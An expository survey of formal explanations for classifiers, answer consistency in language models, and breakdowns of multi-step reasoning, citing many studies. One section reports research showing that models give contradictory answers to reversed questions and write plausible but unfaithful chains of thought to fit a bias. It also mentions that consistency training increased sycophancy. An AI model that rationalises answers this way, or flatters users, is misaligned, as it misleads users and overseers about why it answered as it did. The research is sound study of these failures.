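Decision trees are the easiest classifiers to explain. A tree checks one property of the input at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. To test whether a set of features is sufficient, a program fixes those features, ignores the branches that contradict them, and checks whether all the leaves it can still reach give the same class. This takes little longer than reading the tree.

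In a tree ensemble, such as a random forest, many trees vote, and the program has to consider how their branches combine. In a neural network with ReLU units, each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a network with n such units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units. Finding a counterexample to a proposed explanation is NP-complete in both cases. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) collects complexity results showing that the difficulty also depends heavily on the kind of explanation requested.

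| Model | One minimal sufficient set | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest contrastive set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
| Tree ensemble or neural network | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | NP-hard |

Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size. Σ₂ᵖ is a class that most computer scientists believe includes problems harder than any in NP. Even someone who guessed the smallest set would have to check it against every possible input, so researchers who work on large models usually settle for a minimal set. A model that looks readable can also be hard to explain. According to the slides for *PyXAI* (2026), a talk on a toolkit for explaining tree-based classifiers, many such questions are already NP-hard for a decision list, which is a chain of if-then rules.

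### Scaling to neural networks

The deletion algorithm needs one solver call per feature, so a small photograph with a thousand pixels needs a thousand calls. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) found that the run time of VeriX, which uses this algorithm, rose steeply as images were enlarged from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels. Recent methods try to make each call faster or to test many features at once.

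In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merge neurons that behave alike into a much smaller network whose outputs are ranges. Any set of features that is sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. In their toy example, the original network scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46 on the input (0, 1, 1). With the second and third features fixed, the small network's ranges are 12 to 28 for class 1 and 31 to 59 for class 2. The ranges don't overlap, so class 2 scores higher whatever the value of the first feature. With only the third feature fixed, the ranges are 4 to 28 and 17 to 59. These overlap, so they don't show whether the third feature is sufficient, and the program splits some of the merged neurons apart again. The refined network gives ranges of 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves that the third feature alone is sufficient.

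If the program finishes, it returns the same minimal explanation as the deletion algorithm. It took 41% less time on MNIST (handwritten digits), 36% less on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and 56% less on GTSRB (traffic signs). With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, its explanations averaged 204 of the image's 784 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard method. But explaining a traffic sign still took nearly three hours on average.

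In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) first calculate a rough range of values for every neuron. If these ranges prove a feature irrelevant, the program skips the solver. Otherwise, it uses the ranges to simplify the solver's formulas. This cut explanation time by up to 89% with no loss of exactness.

FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, gives up some exactness for speed. It tries to drop many pixels together, which is risky because pixels that are irrelevant one at a time may matter together. In the timetable example, the course stays closed if only R1 or only R3 is removed, but opens if both are. FAME therefore adds up upper limits on how much each pixel could change the scores, and drops a group only if the total is too small to change which class wins. Because these limits can overestimate the pixels' effects, FAME may keep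 pixels that an exact solver would drop. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, it produced explanations of 322 features in 7.4 seconds, against 338 features in 185 seconds for VERIX+, the best earlier tool. On a simpler traffic-sign network, its explanations were slightly larger than those of VERIX+.

The paper also tests FAME on ResNet-2B, a small image classifier with two residual blocks, using CIFAR-10 photographs of 1,024 pixels. VERIX+ consistently timed out or ran out of memory. FAME's main stage took about 32 minutes per image on a data-center processor and removed an average of 476 pixels from the explanation. The paper reports a lower average of 241 for the complete procedure. That leaves about 783 pixels, or three quarters of the image, in the explanation, so a person can learn very little from it.

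*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) changes the definition of an explanation. On a large network, the solver often runs out of time while testing a feature, and the standard algorithm then keeps that feature as if it were necessary. For a breast cancer classifier with nine features, the standard algorithm returns features 6, 7 and 9, although the solver timed out on 7 and 9 and those two may not matter. The new algorithm labels feature 7 "unknown" and lets it vary in later tests, which makes it easier to find inputs that change the class. It finds such inputs for features 6, 8 and 9. On a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLU units, the standard explanation covered much of the image. The pixels for which the new algorithm found a class-changing input formed a small group that pointed to a recognizable change in the digit.

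The guarantees in these image experiments are narrower than the definition of an abductive explanation suggests. On ResNet-2B, the guarantee holds only if each pixel outside the explanation varies by at most two brightness steps out of 255, so painting over one of them could still change the class. The networks are also small by current standards. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reduces the number of solver calls to the logarithm of the number of features, but only for networks that process each feature separately and add up the results. According to the paper, the solvers do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. Large language models are far beyond what they can handle, so these methods cannot produce a minimal explanation of a language model's answer.

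### Explanations that are minimal but long

An explanation may be too long to read even if no feature can be removed from it. In the experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues, abductive explanations for small neural networks averaged about 20 features, on datasets that averaged 27. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, treat this length as a drawback because of people's cognitive limits. They look instead for sets of features that make the prediction very likely but don't guarantee it.

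This relaxation makes explanations shorter, but the deletion algorithm may no longer find a minimal set. Suppose that one loan applicant in ten has a high income, half have debt, half have a guarantor, and these facts are independent. The classifier then refuses 92.5% of all applicants but only 25% of those with a high income, so fixing the high income of the refused applicant in the second row of the loan table makes a refusal much less likely. A set of features can therefore fail a 90% threshold even though a smaller set passes, and a feature the algorithm had to keep may become unnecessary after it deletes others. Finding a minimal set of this kind is NP-hard even for a single decision tree.

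### Feature scores and the dispute over SHAP

Most people who explain classifiers score each feature instead of finding a sufficient set. The best-known method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The calculation fixes an applicant's features one at a time and records how each step changes the average output over everyone who matches the features fixed so far. A feature's score is the average change from fixing it, taken over all possible orders of the features.

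For the same applicant with high income, debt and no guarantor, the scores add up to the drop from the average approval rate of 7.5% to zero. Income gets +0.375, and debt and the missing guarantor get −0.225 each. Income has the largest score, even though it is in no abductive explanation of the refusal and she would have been refused whatever she earned.

Critics object to such scores. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) and *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) compare Shapley values with abductive explanations. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) call the use of Shapley values a prime example of a provable lack of rigor, which can mislead people who make high-stakes decisions. A bank employee who assumed that the largest score identified the main reason would misinform this applicant.

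SHAP's positive score correctly indicates that a high income made approval more likely, which an abductive explanation leaves out. SHAP measures average influence across a population, while an abductive explanation identifies what is enough to settle one case, so a disagreement between them does not by itself make either one wrong. SHAP also only needs to run the classifier on many inputs, so people can use it on models that no solver can handle.

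SHAP's critics still use scores, and object mostly to the quantity SHAP averages. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) keeps the Shapley formula but applies it to a function built from contrastive explanations. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, presents a replacement called nuSHAP.

Heuristic methods that do aim for sufficient sets are easier to test. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues checked two of them, Anchors and SIS, on 100 images from each of their three datasets. Anchors gave a sufficient set for 25% of the digits, 3% of the photographs and 17% of the traffic signs, and SIS did worse on all three. Anchors looks only for a set that is nearly sufficient, so its result can meet that goal and still fail a test against every possible small change. Anchors also took about half a second per digit, while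 the exact method took two minutes. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* describes a way to combine the two approaches, in which a solver corrects a heuristic explanation and makes it minimal.

### Errors in the explanation tools

A program designed to produce provably correct explanations can still have bugs. In 2025 Xuanxiang Huang and three colleagues reported that the PyXAI toolkit had returned many incorrect or non-minimal explanations. Its developers replied in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*. They confirmed and fixed one bug, in how PyXAI handled a random forest whose trees voted equally for two classes. Before the fix, any proof about such a forest applied to a slightly different classifier. PyXAI's *Release Notes* list later fixes, including one for incorrect XGBoost predictions.

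PyXAI's developers attribute the other discrepancies to a difference in definitions. Suppose a classifier recommends a medication to anyone who is over 5 and either no older than 30 or unvaccinated. For an unvaccinated 25-year-old, Huang's definition gives the single explanation "age is 25". PyXAI uses the conditions inside the trees and gives two explanations, "over 5 and no older than 30" and "over 5 and unvaccinated". Huang's team counted the second as an error because age alone is enough. But a doctor who knows that children must not take the drug could see from PyXAI's explanations that the classifier would recommend it to a six-year-old, which "age is 25" would not show. Several of the critics have also worked on explanations that use ranges, such as those in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (2025). Calling an explanation "minimal" guarantees little unless the tool's documentation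 specifies what its explanations consist of, such as exact feature values or conditions from the trees.

Certificates could help catch some of these bugs by letting an independent checker confirm that a set of features is sufficient and that no smaller subset of it is. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) reported work on such certificates only for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature never lowers the predicted class. The checker would still need its own correct description of how the classifier works, including what it does when the trees tie.

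## Consistency between one answer and the next

Statements are consistent if they can all be true together. We can apply this to a system that answers questions by turning each answer into a statement, so that a "no" to "Is Algorithms open?" becomes "Algorithms is not open". The system is consistent if all these statements can be true together with obvious background facts, such as the fact that two films can't each be longer than the other.

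Comparing answers two at a time can miss a contradiction. Suppose a website tells a student that taking Algorithms in semester 2 requires taking Data Structures in semester 1, that she can take Algorithms in semester 2, and that nobody can take Data Structures in semester 1. Any two of these answers can be true together, but all three cannot.

Consistent answers can also all be false. A chatbot might tell her that the department teaches Data Structures in semester 1, that the physics lab can move and that the university has no cap on credits. All three claims are false under the timetable's rules, but they could all be true at another university, so a chatbot that stuck to them would never contradict itself.

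### Why a knowledge base must be consistent

In ordinary logic, a contradiction entails every statement (the principle of explosion). The clerk's rule put every new student in Data Structures in semester 1 (*d*), which contradicted R2 (¬*d*). Let *f* be any unrelated statement, such as "the library is on fire".

| Line | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | The clerk's rule |
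| 2 | d ∨ f | Line 1, because "d or anything" is true whenever d is |
| 3 | ¬d | R2 |
| 4 | f | Lines 2 and 3 |

A proof checker would accept this proof because each step is valid. The same four lines could be used to prove either that the student has graduated or that she hasn't.

A solver tests a knowledge base for consistency by searching for a situation that satisfies all the rules, with no question added. R1 to R5 pass, because they are all true when *a*, *d* and *m* are false. They fail when the clerk's rule is added, and the deletion algorithm can narrow the conflict down to that rule and R2. Systems in which a language model writes the rules can use the same test to catch some of the model's mistakes.

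Rules can also be consistent until a particular case comes up. If the clerk's rule applied only to exchange students, the rules would pass the test until the university enrolled one of them, so the solver has to repeat the test with each student's details.

Once the rules and details have passed a consistency check, everything a sound solver derives from them is consistent too. This is because each conclusion is true in every situation that satisfies the rules and details, and at least one such situation exists. The solver doesn't need a record of its earlier answers, but a new answer may contradict an earlier one if someone changes a rule in between.

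Real rule books often conflict, but the people who use them don't draw arbitrary conclusions from the contradictions. Lawyers usually let a later law override an earlier one and a specific rule override a general one. A solver can do this only if someone writes down the priorities. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* that medical knowledge bases frequently contain errors, outdated information and conflicting guidelines. Existing tools can find the rules behind a contradiction so that people can repair them, but they miss a false rule that contradicts nothing else.

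### How language models contradict themselves

A language model produces each answer from the text it is given, without comparing that answer with the ones it gave in other conversations. Small changes to a question can therefore lead to incompatible answers.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models a question and then the same question with "not" or a similar expression inserted. A model that correctly answered "Madrid" to "What is the capital of Spain?" might also answer "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models tested repeated a correct first answer 37% to 71% of the time. The rate was about 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Few people ask such questions, and a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a typing error. But the models repeated the original answer more often when they were more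 confident of it, although knowing the answer should make it easier to avoid.

The researchers found a likely reason inside four of the open models. A negation weakens the retrieval of the original answer and strengthens an alternative that the model favors for that type of answer, such as Paris for capitals. The model still gives the original answer if its support for that answer is strong enough, or if that answer is also the favored one. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also reports very different accuracy depending on whether the same negation is written as a prefix or as the word "not".

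For rewording more generally, Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 questions in five versions each. One question gives the rule that rain makes the ground wet, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. Another version turns the rule around: "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the original questions right, but it got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them. If the other versions had been equally easy and the errors independent, that figure would have been about 95%. Turning rules around caused the most trouble, while putting a question in the passive voice made almost no difference. (This measure is stricter than consistency, because a model that was wrong in the same way on all five versions would also fail.)

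The reasoning model o4-mini got all five versions right for 96.9% of the questions. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini from 60.3% to 85.4%, but the larger GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 improved on stacked negations but got much worse on questions about "all" and "some". On 119 of those 250 questions, it replied "Cannot be determined" when there was a definite answer.

Swapping the nouns in a logic problem shouldn't change the answer either. If all dogs are mammals and Rex is a dog, then Rex is a mammal, and the reasoning is equally valid if "spoon" replaces "dog". Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025), in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, tested five small open models on 81 problems before and after the swaps. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 86% to 48% when it answered directly, and from 93% to 73% with a chain of thought. Three of the five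 models hardly changed when they used a chain of thought.

The researchers also had each model translate the problems into formulas for a solver. This kept the change in accuracy under five points for every model, but accuracy on the original problems was only 60% to 70%, compared with 88% to 93% with a chain of thought. Even on the swapped problems, every model did better with a chain of thought than with the solver. The solver's answer doesn't depend on what the nouns mean, but a bad translation can still make it wrong.

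A model can also learn a relation in only one direction. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". If the model hasn't learned the reversed fact, its answers are incomplete but not contradictory. They become contradictory when it answers in both directions and the answers conflict.

### Yes to both questions

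In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found that models sometimes answer yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", or no to both, and write a plausible argument each time. They used 4,834 pairs of questions on topics such as film lengths, book release dates and lake locations. They chose little-known subjects to make the questions hard, and left out pairs with very close values, since "no" to both is correct for two films of equal length. Each model answered every question ten times, writing a chain of thought each time.

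Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses. One response explained that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 responses. One of these argued that places on different continents are not south of each other "in any practical sense". A reader who saw only one of the two arguments would have little reason to suspect a problem.

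The researchers counted a pair only if the contradiction was systematic. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean toward yes or no on that type of question, and the less accurate answers had to err in the same direction.

| Model | Contradictory pairs | Model | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
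| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (no assistant training) | 3.25% | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long thinking | 0.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking | 0.04% |

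All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best of them already contradicted themselves on only two pairs out of 4,834. The lowest rates may partly reflect unclear questions. Improvements to the filter brought the range of rates down from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%, but one of the researchers still judged about 2% of a sample of the filtered pairs to be ambiguous. Ambiguity in about 2% of pairs could not account for GPT-4o-mini's 13% contradiction rate.

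Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself slightly more often when it could use up to 64,000 thinking tokens instead of 1,024. It was more consistent with the smaller limit partly because it often declined to answer for lack of information, whereas with the larger limit it made up reasons for a yes or a no.

A contradictory pair proves that at least one answer is wrong. Arcuschin and colleagues go further and call the explanations unfaithful, because they think a bias toward yes or no often determines the answer and the model then writes reasons to fit. In Llama 3.3 70B, they could predict about two thirds of the variation in this bias from the model's internal state before it began its chain of thought. Alternatively, reversing a question may make the model recall different facts. In roughly half the contradictory pairs, the model was inconsistent only about facts, for example giving two release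 dates for one film. But in about 18%, the facts stayed the same and the argument changed, which different recall can't explain. Experiments that plant hints in a prompt test for hidden influences more directly.

### Choosing the most probable consistent answers

One way to remove contradictions is to ask the model every question, estimate the probability it assigns to each answer, and have a solver pick the most probable combination that breaks no rule. The calculation below applies this method to Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers about the river and the salt flat. It uses the frequency of each answer as its probability, counts every response other than "no" as a "yes", and treats the two questions as independent.

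| River south of salt flat? | Salt flat south of river? | Probability | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.99 × 0.63 = 0.624 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.99 × 0.37 = 0.366 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.01 × 0.63 = 0.006 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 0.01 × 0.37 = 0.004 | No |

The solver rejects "no" to both questions, although that is the most probable combination, and chooses the correct pair of answers. This works because the model assigned a much higher probability to its correct answer than to its wrong one. If the wrong answer had had the higher probability, the solver would have kept it and changed the correct answer to a wrong one.

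Someone also has to tell the solver that two places can't each be south of the other. With many linked questions, finding the best combination of answers is NP-hard. The method repairs the answers but doesn't update the explanations. The model's most common argument about the salt flat was for "no", so a website that now answers "yes" needs a new explanation.

### Training for consistency

Developers can instead train the model to contradict itself less. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it never directly penalizes a contradiction between two of them. Pres and colleagues, in a position paper from August 2026, propose to score related answers together. Let φ be 0 if the answers y₁ and y₂ to questions x₁ and x₂ are consistent, and −1 if they are not. One version of their proposal chooses the model's parameters θ to maximize

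$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\big]$$

where 𝓛 is the usual training score, 𝔼 is the average over the model's answers, and λ sets how much consistency counts. Nobody needs to know which river is further south to penalize a "no" to both questions. For the same reason, φ can't push the model toward the truth, and a model trained on φ alone could score perfectly by giving vague answers to everything. The 𝓛 term is there to prevent this.

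The paper also notes that a model under pressure to be consistent may lose flexibility on tasks where the context should change the answer. It cites an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

There is some evidence that targeted training can make contradictions rarer, though it can't guarantee that the next two answers will be consistent. Yoon and colleagues trained models to shift their preferences further under negation when they were more confident of the original answer. The models then gave the same answer to a question and its negation less often, and their general abilities suffered less than under standard fine-tuning. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest penalizing identical answers to reversed questions, but they did not test this.

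### Reasoning with contradictions

Allen and colleagues accept that a language model will contradict itself, so they use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't entail every statement. For each simple statement, such as "Valium is a sedative", the program queries the model separately on whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it. The shares below are for three larger models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, on short factual questions.

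| Can verify? | Can refute? | Result | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True | 23% |
| No | Yes | False | 36% |
| Yes | Yes | Contradictory | 31% |
| No | No | Unknown | 11% |

The researchers compared this with asking the model whether a statement is true, using 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two benchmarks. They scored both methods by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on true and false statements. Asking twice raised the score by about 6 points on average, and from 0.657 to 0.736 for the larger models on the short factual questions. But the program gave a definite verdict on only 50% to 59% of the pairs, and its score covers only those. The simpler method was scored on every pair. Some of the gain may therefore come from skipping hard questions, and a fairer test would let the simpler method skip as many. Asking twice also used about twice as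 many tokens and took 2.6 to 3 times as long.

In a demonstration on drug safety, the researchers entered 228 statements, some of them deliberately false, such as a rule that drugs like Valium are not addictive. The program derived 712 more and queried GPT-4o about each one. It found 92 conflicts between the knowledge base and the model, including one for each of the 25 opioids that the rules had labeled nonaddictive. The paraconsistent program marked the disputed statements and kept using the rest, whereas an ordinary solver that accepted both sides of these conflicts could have derived any statement. The run took just under 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent on calls to GPT-4o.

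Allen and colleagues prove that their reasoning is sound and complete. Soundness means that if the program derives a conclusion from some premises, the conclusion holds under every set of verify-and-refute results that makes the premises hold. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on the language model being right. If GPT-4o wrongly verified that Valium is safe to take with alcohol, the program could derive dangerous advice from that and still be sound, just as a solver is sound when R2 is out of date. The proof also assumes that the wording put to the model matches the formula, and that the model's answers don't change during the reasoning. To keep the answers from changing, the program stores the first result for each statement and reuses it, even if it is wrong.

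The logic also loses some ordinary inferences. It blocks explosion by disallowing both the step from "d" to "d or f" and the step from "d or f" and "not d" to "f". The timetable's refusal uses the second step to get from "¬a ∨ d" (R1) and "¬d" (R2) to "¬a". In a logic where *d* can be both true and false, R1 and R2 can both hold while the student takes Algorithms, so the rules no longer prove that the course is closed.

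## Failures of multi-step reasoning in language models

A language model that never contradicts itself from one answer to the next can still make a mistake partway through a single long derivation. Critics have argued that such mistakes follow from the way language models learn. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models learn statistical features, which are surface properties of a problem, such as its number of rules, that correlate with the answer without determining it.
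2. Statistical features do not determine the answers to logic problems.
3. Therefore, the long derivations of language models are unreliable.

Statistical features such as the number and length of rules don't settle logical questions. For example, R1 (¬a ∨ d) and R2 (¬d) entail that the student cannot take Algorithms. Replacing R2 with R4 (¬m) leaves the number and length of the rules unchanged, but they no longer entail the refusal. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models rely on such features. Even if they do, the conclusion doesn't yet follow, because a model could use features that give the right answer nearly all the time. The argument also needs a reason why models would do worse on long derivations than on short ones.

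### What BERT learned from logic puzzles

The most careful test of the claim about statistical features is *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022). They trained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on a set of puzzles called SimpleLogic. Each puzzle lists some facts ("Alice is tender") and rules ("If tender, then homely"), and asks whether they prove that another adjective applies to Alice. The adjectives are arbitrary labels, so BERT needs no knowledge of the world. Each puzzle has 5 to 30 adjectives and up to 120 rules, and takes at most six reasoning steps to answer.

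A procedure called forward chaining solves every such puzzle. It starts from the facts, applies each rule whose conditions all hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT, which passes text through a series of layers, could carry out this procedure. They worked out parameters that make the first layer parse the puzzle and each later layer perform one round of forward chaining. With n layers, this network solves any puzzle that needs up to n − 2 steps. They built the 12-layer version, and it solved every puzzle of up to ten steps, so if a trained BERT fails at six steps, the reason is not that the network is too small.

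The researchers generated training puzzles in two ways. In the "rules-first" method, they picked rules and facts at random and then computed which adjectives followed. In the "answers-first" method, they decided at random which adjectives were true and then picked rules and facts that agreed. Either method can produce any puzzle in SimpleLogic. They made 560,000 puzzles with each method and trained a separate BERT on each set. The table gives each model's accuracy by the number of reasoning steps.

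| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Forward chaining works equally well no matter how a puzzle was made, so a model that had learned it would not drop from 95.5% to 57.3% accuracy. Training on both sets together gave near-perfect scores on both. But on puzzles made with a slightly modified answers-first method, which gave them more alternative proofs, accuracy at six steps fell to 55.2%.

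One clue BERT had picked up was the number of rules. Adding a rule never invalidates a proof and sometimes makes a new one possible, so the answer is more likely to be "yes" when a puzzle has more rules. In the rules-first set, the answer was "yes" for about half the puzzles with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80. To test whether BERT used this clue, the researchers made a balanced set in which "yes" and "no" were equally common at every number of rules up to 80. The original rules-first model's six-step accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on this set. A model trained on the balanced set scored 94.4% on it, and also did better than the original model on six-step answers-first puzzles, scoring 68.1% compared with 57.3%.

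A model that used this clue on the timetable would become more confident of the refusal when a clerk entered the irrelevant credit cap.

Developers can't realistically remove every such clue from the training data. Balancing the number of rules meant generating ten times as many puzzles and discarding most of them. Clues are also stronger in combination. Of the rules-first puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% had the answer "yes". The share rose to 97.5% for those whose rules also had a certain average length, and to 99.1% for those that had exactly 58 rules as well. Balancing that single combination would take at least 55 times as many puzzles.

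These experiments establish the first premise for BERT. The rules-first model probably also learned something close to the correct procedure for short chains, since it got 99.3% of the two-step answers-first puzzles right. The result for BERT may not hold for later models. BERT had to answer in a single pass through its layers, whereas later models can use a chain of thought to carry out much longer procedures than their layers alone would allow.

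### How small errors add up

*Faith and Fate* (Nouha Dziri and colleagues, 2023) found that transformers, the type of network that includes BERT and today's language models, did worse as chains of reasoning grew longer. A model might fail on a long chain only because it lacks one of the facts. To rule this out, *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on questions about the order of historical events, such as whether the telephone or flight came first, and counted only questions for which the model could reliably supply every fact when asked separately. Once questions combined about six facts, all four models in the comparison got at least two thirds of them wrong. Letting the models write a chain of thought cut failures by a factor of three to five.

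The usual explanation for the effect of length is that errors compound. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened earlier, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. The probability of getting t steps right is then pᵗ. At 99% per step, the probability of getting 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Chance of 1,000 correct steps | Length with a 50% chance of success |
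|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | almost zero | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | about 6,930 steps |

The last column comes from a formula in Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The length at which a model still succeeds with probability s is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Because errors compound, a small gain in per-step accuracy can greatly extend the derivations a model can complete. By the formula, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step lets a model complete derivations about ten times as long with the same chance of success, though a test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points.

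The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a simple task that requires no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake when it answered without a chain of thought.

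To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were all correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. After a series of wrong totals, another wrong total may be a more probable continuation than the correct one. Errors in these models are not independent, so predicting later accuracy from first-turn accuracy gives too high an estimate.

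Reasoning models did not have this problem. At turn 100, Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were equally accurate whether the earlier answers in their history were all wrong or all correct. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model less likely to continue the pattern in its context. The models also did not refer back to their earlier answers when working out a new one.

The researchers then measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 could add at most six, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 could add over 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If the formula held, GPT-5 would need an accuracy of about 99.99% per step to add that many. But addition is an unusually easy multi-step task, because a model can add the numbers in separate groups, whereas in many derivations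 each step depends on the one before.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle is large enough. They used four puzzles whose size they could vary. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one, so a tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In the river crossing puzzle, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping checkers along a line and rearranging stacks of blocks.

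The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking turned on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, the models without long chains of thought did as well or better and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and every model's accuracy fell to zero on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves respectively. As the puzzles neared the size where accuracy collapsed, these models' chains of thought became shorter, although most were well under the 64,000-token limit. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt made almost no difference.

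The number of moves a puzzle required did not reliably predict whether a model would solve it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly every five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed on a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river crossings are rare on the web, so the model had seen few of them in training. That would fit the idea that models learn patterns from their data instead of general procedures, but the researchers couldn't inspect the training data to check.

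*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, raised several objections, including one about output length. Each move takes about ten tokens to write down, so no model could list the moves for more than about 13 disks in 64,000 tokens. In another person's replication, a model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, several models nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

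Lawsen's most damaging objection was that some of the river crossings had no solution. A boat that holds three people can't get six or more pairs across, yet the Apple researchers had counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure. Lawsen also traced the compounding calculation to *Faith and Fate* and objected that the calculation assumes a model can't recognize its limits and adapt.

The Apple researchers answered in a revised version of their paper, which removed the river crossings with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that the models had already failed at three pairs, where a solution exists, and at eight disks, where the list of moves easily fits within the limit. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, so the models were not just cutting a correct list short.

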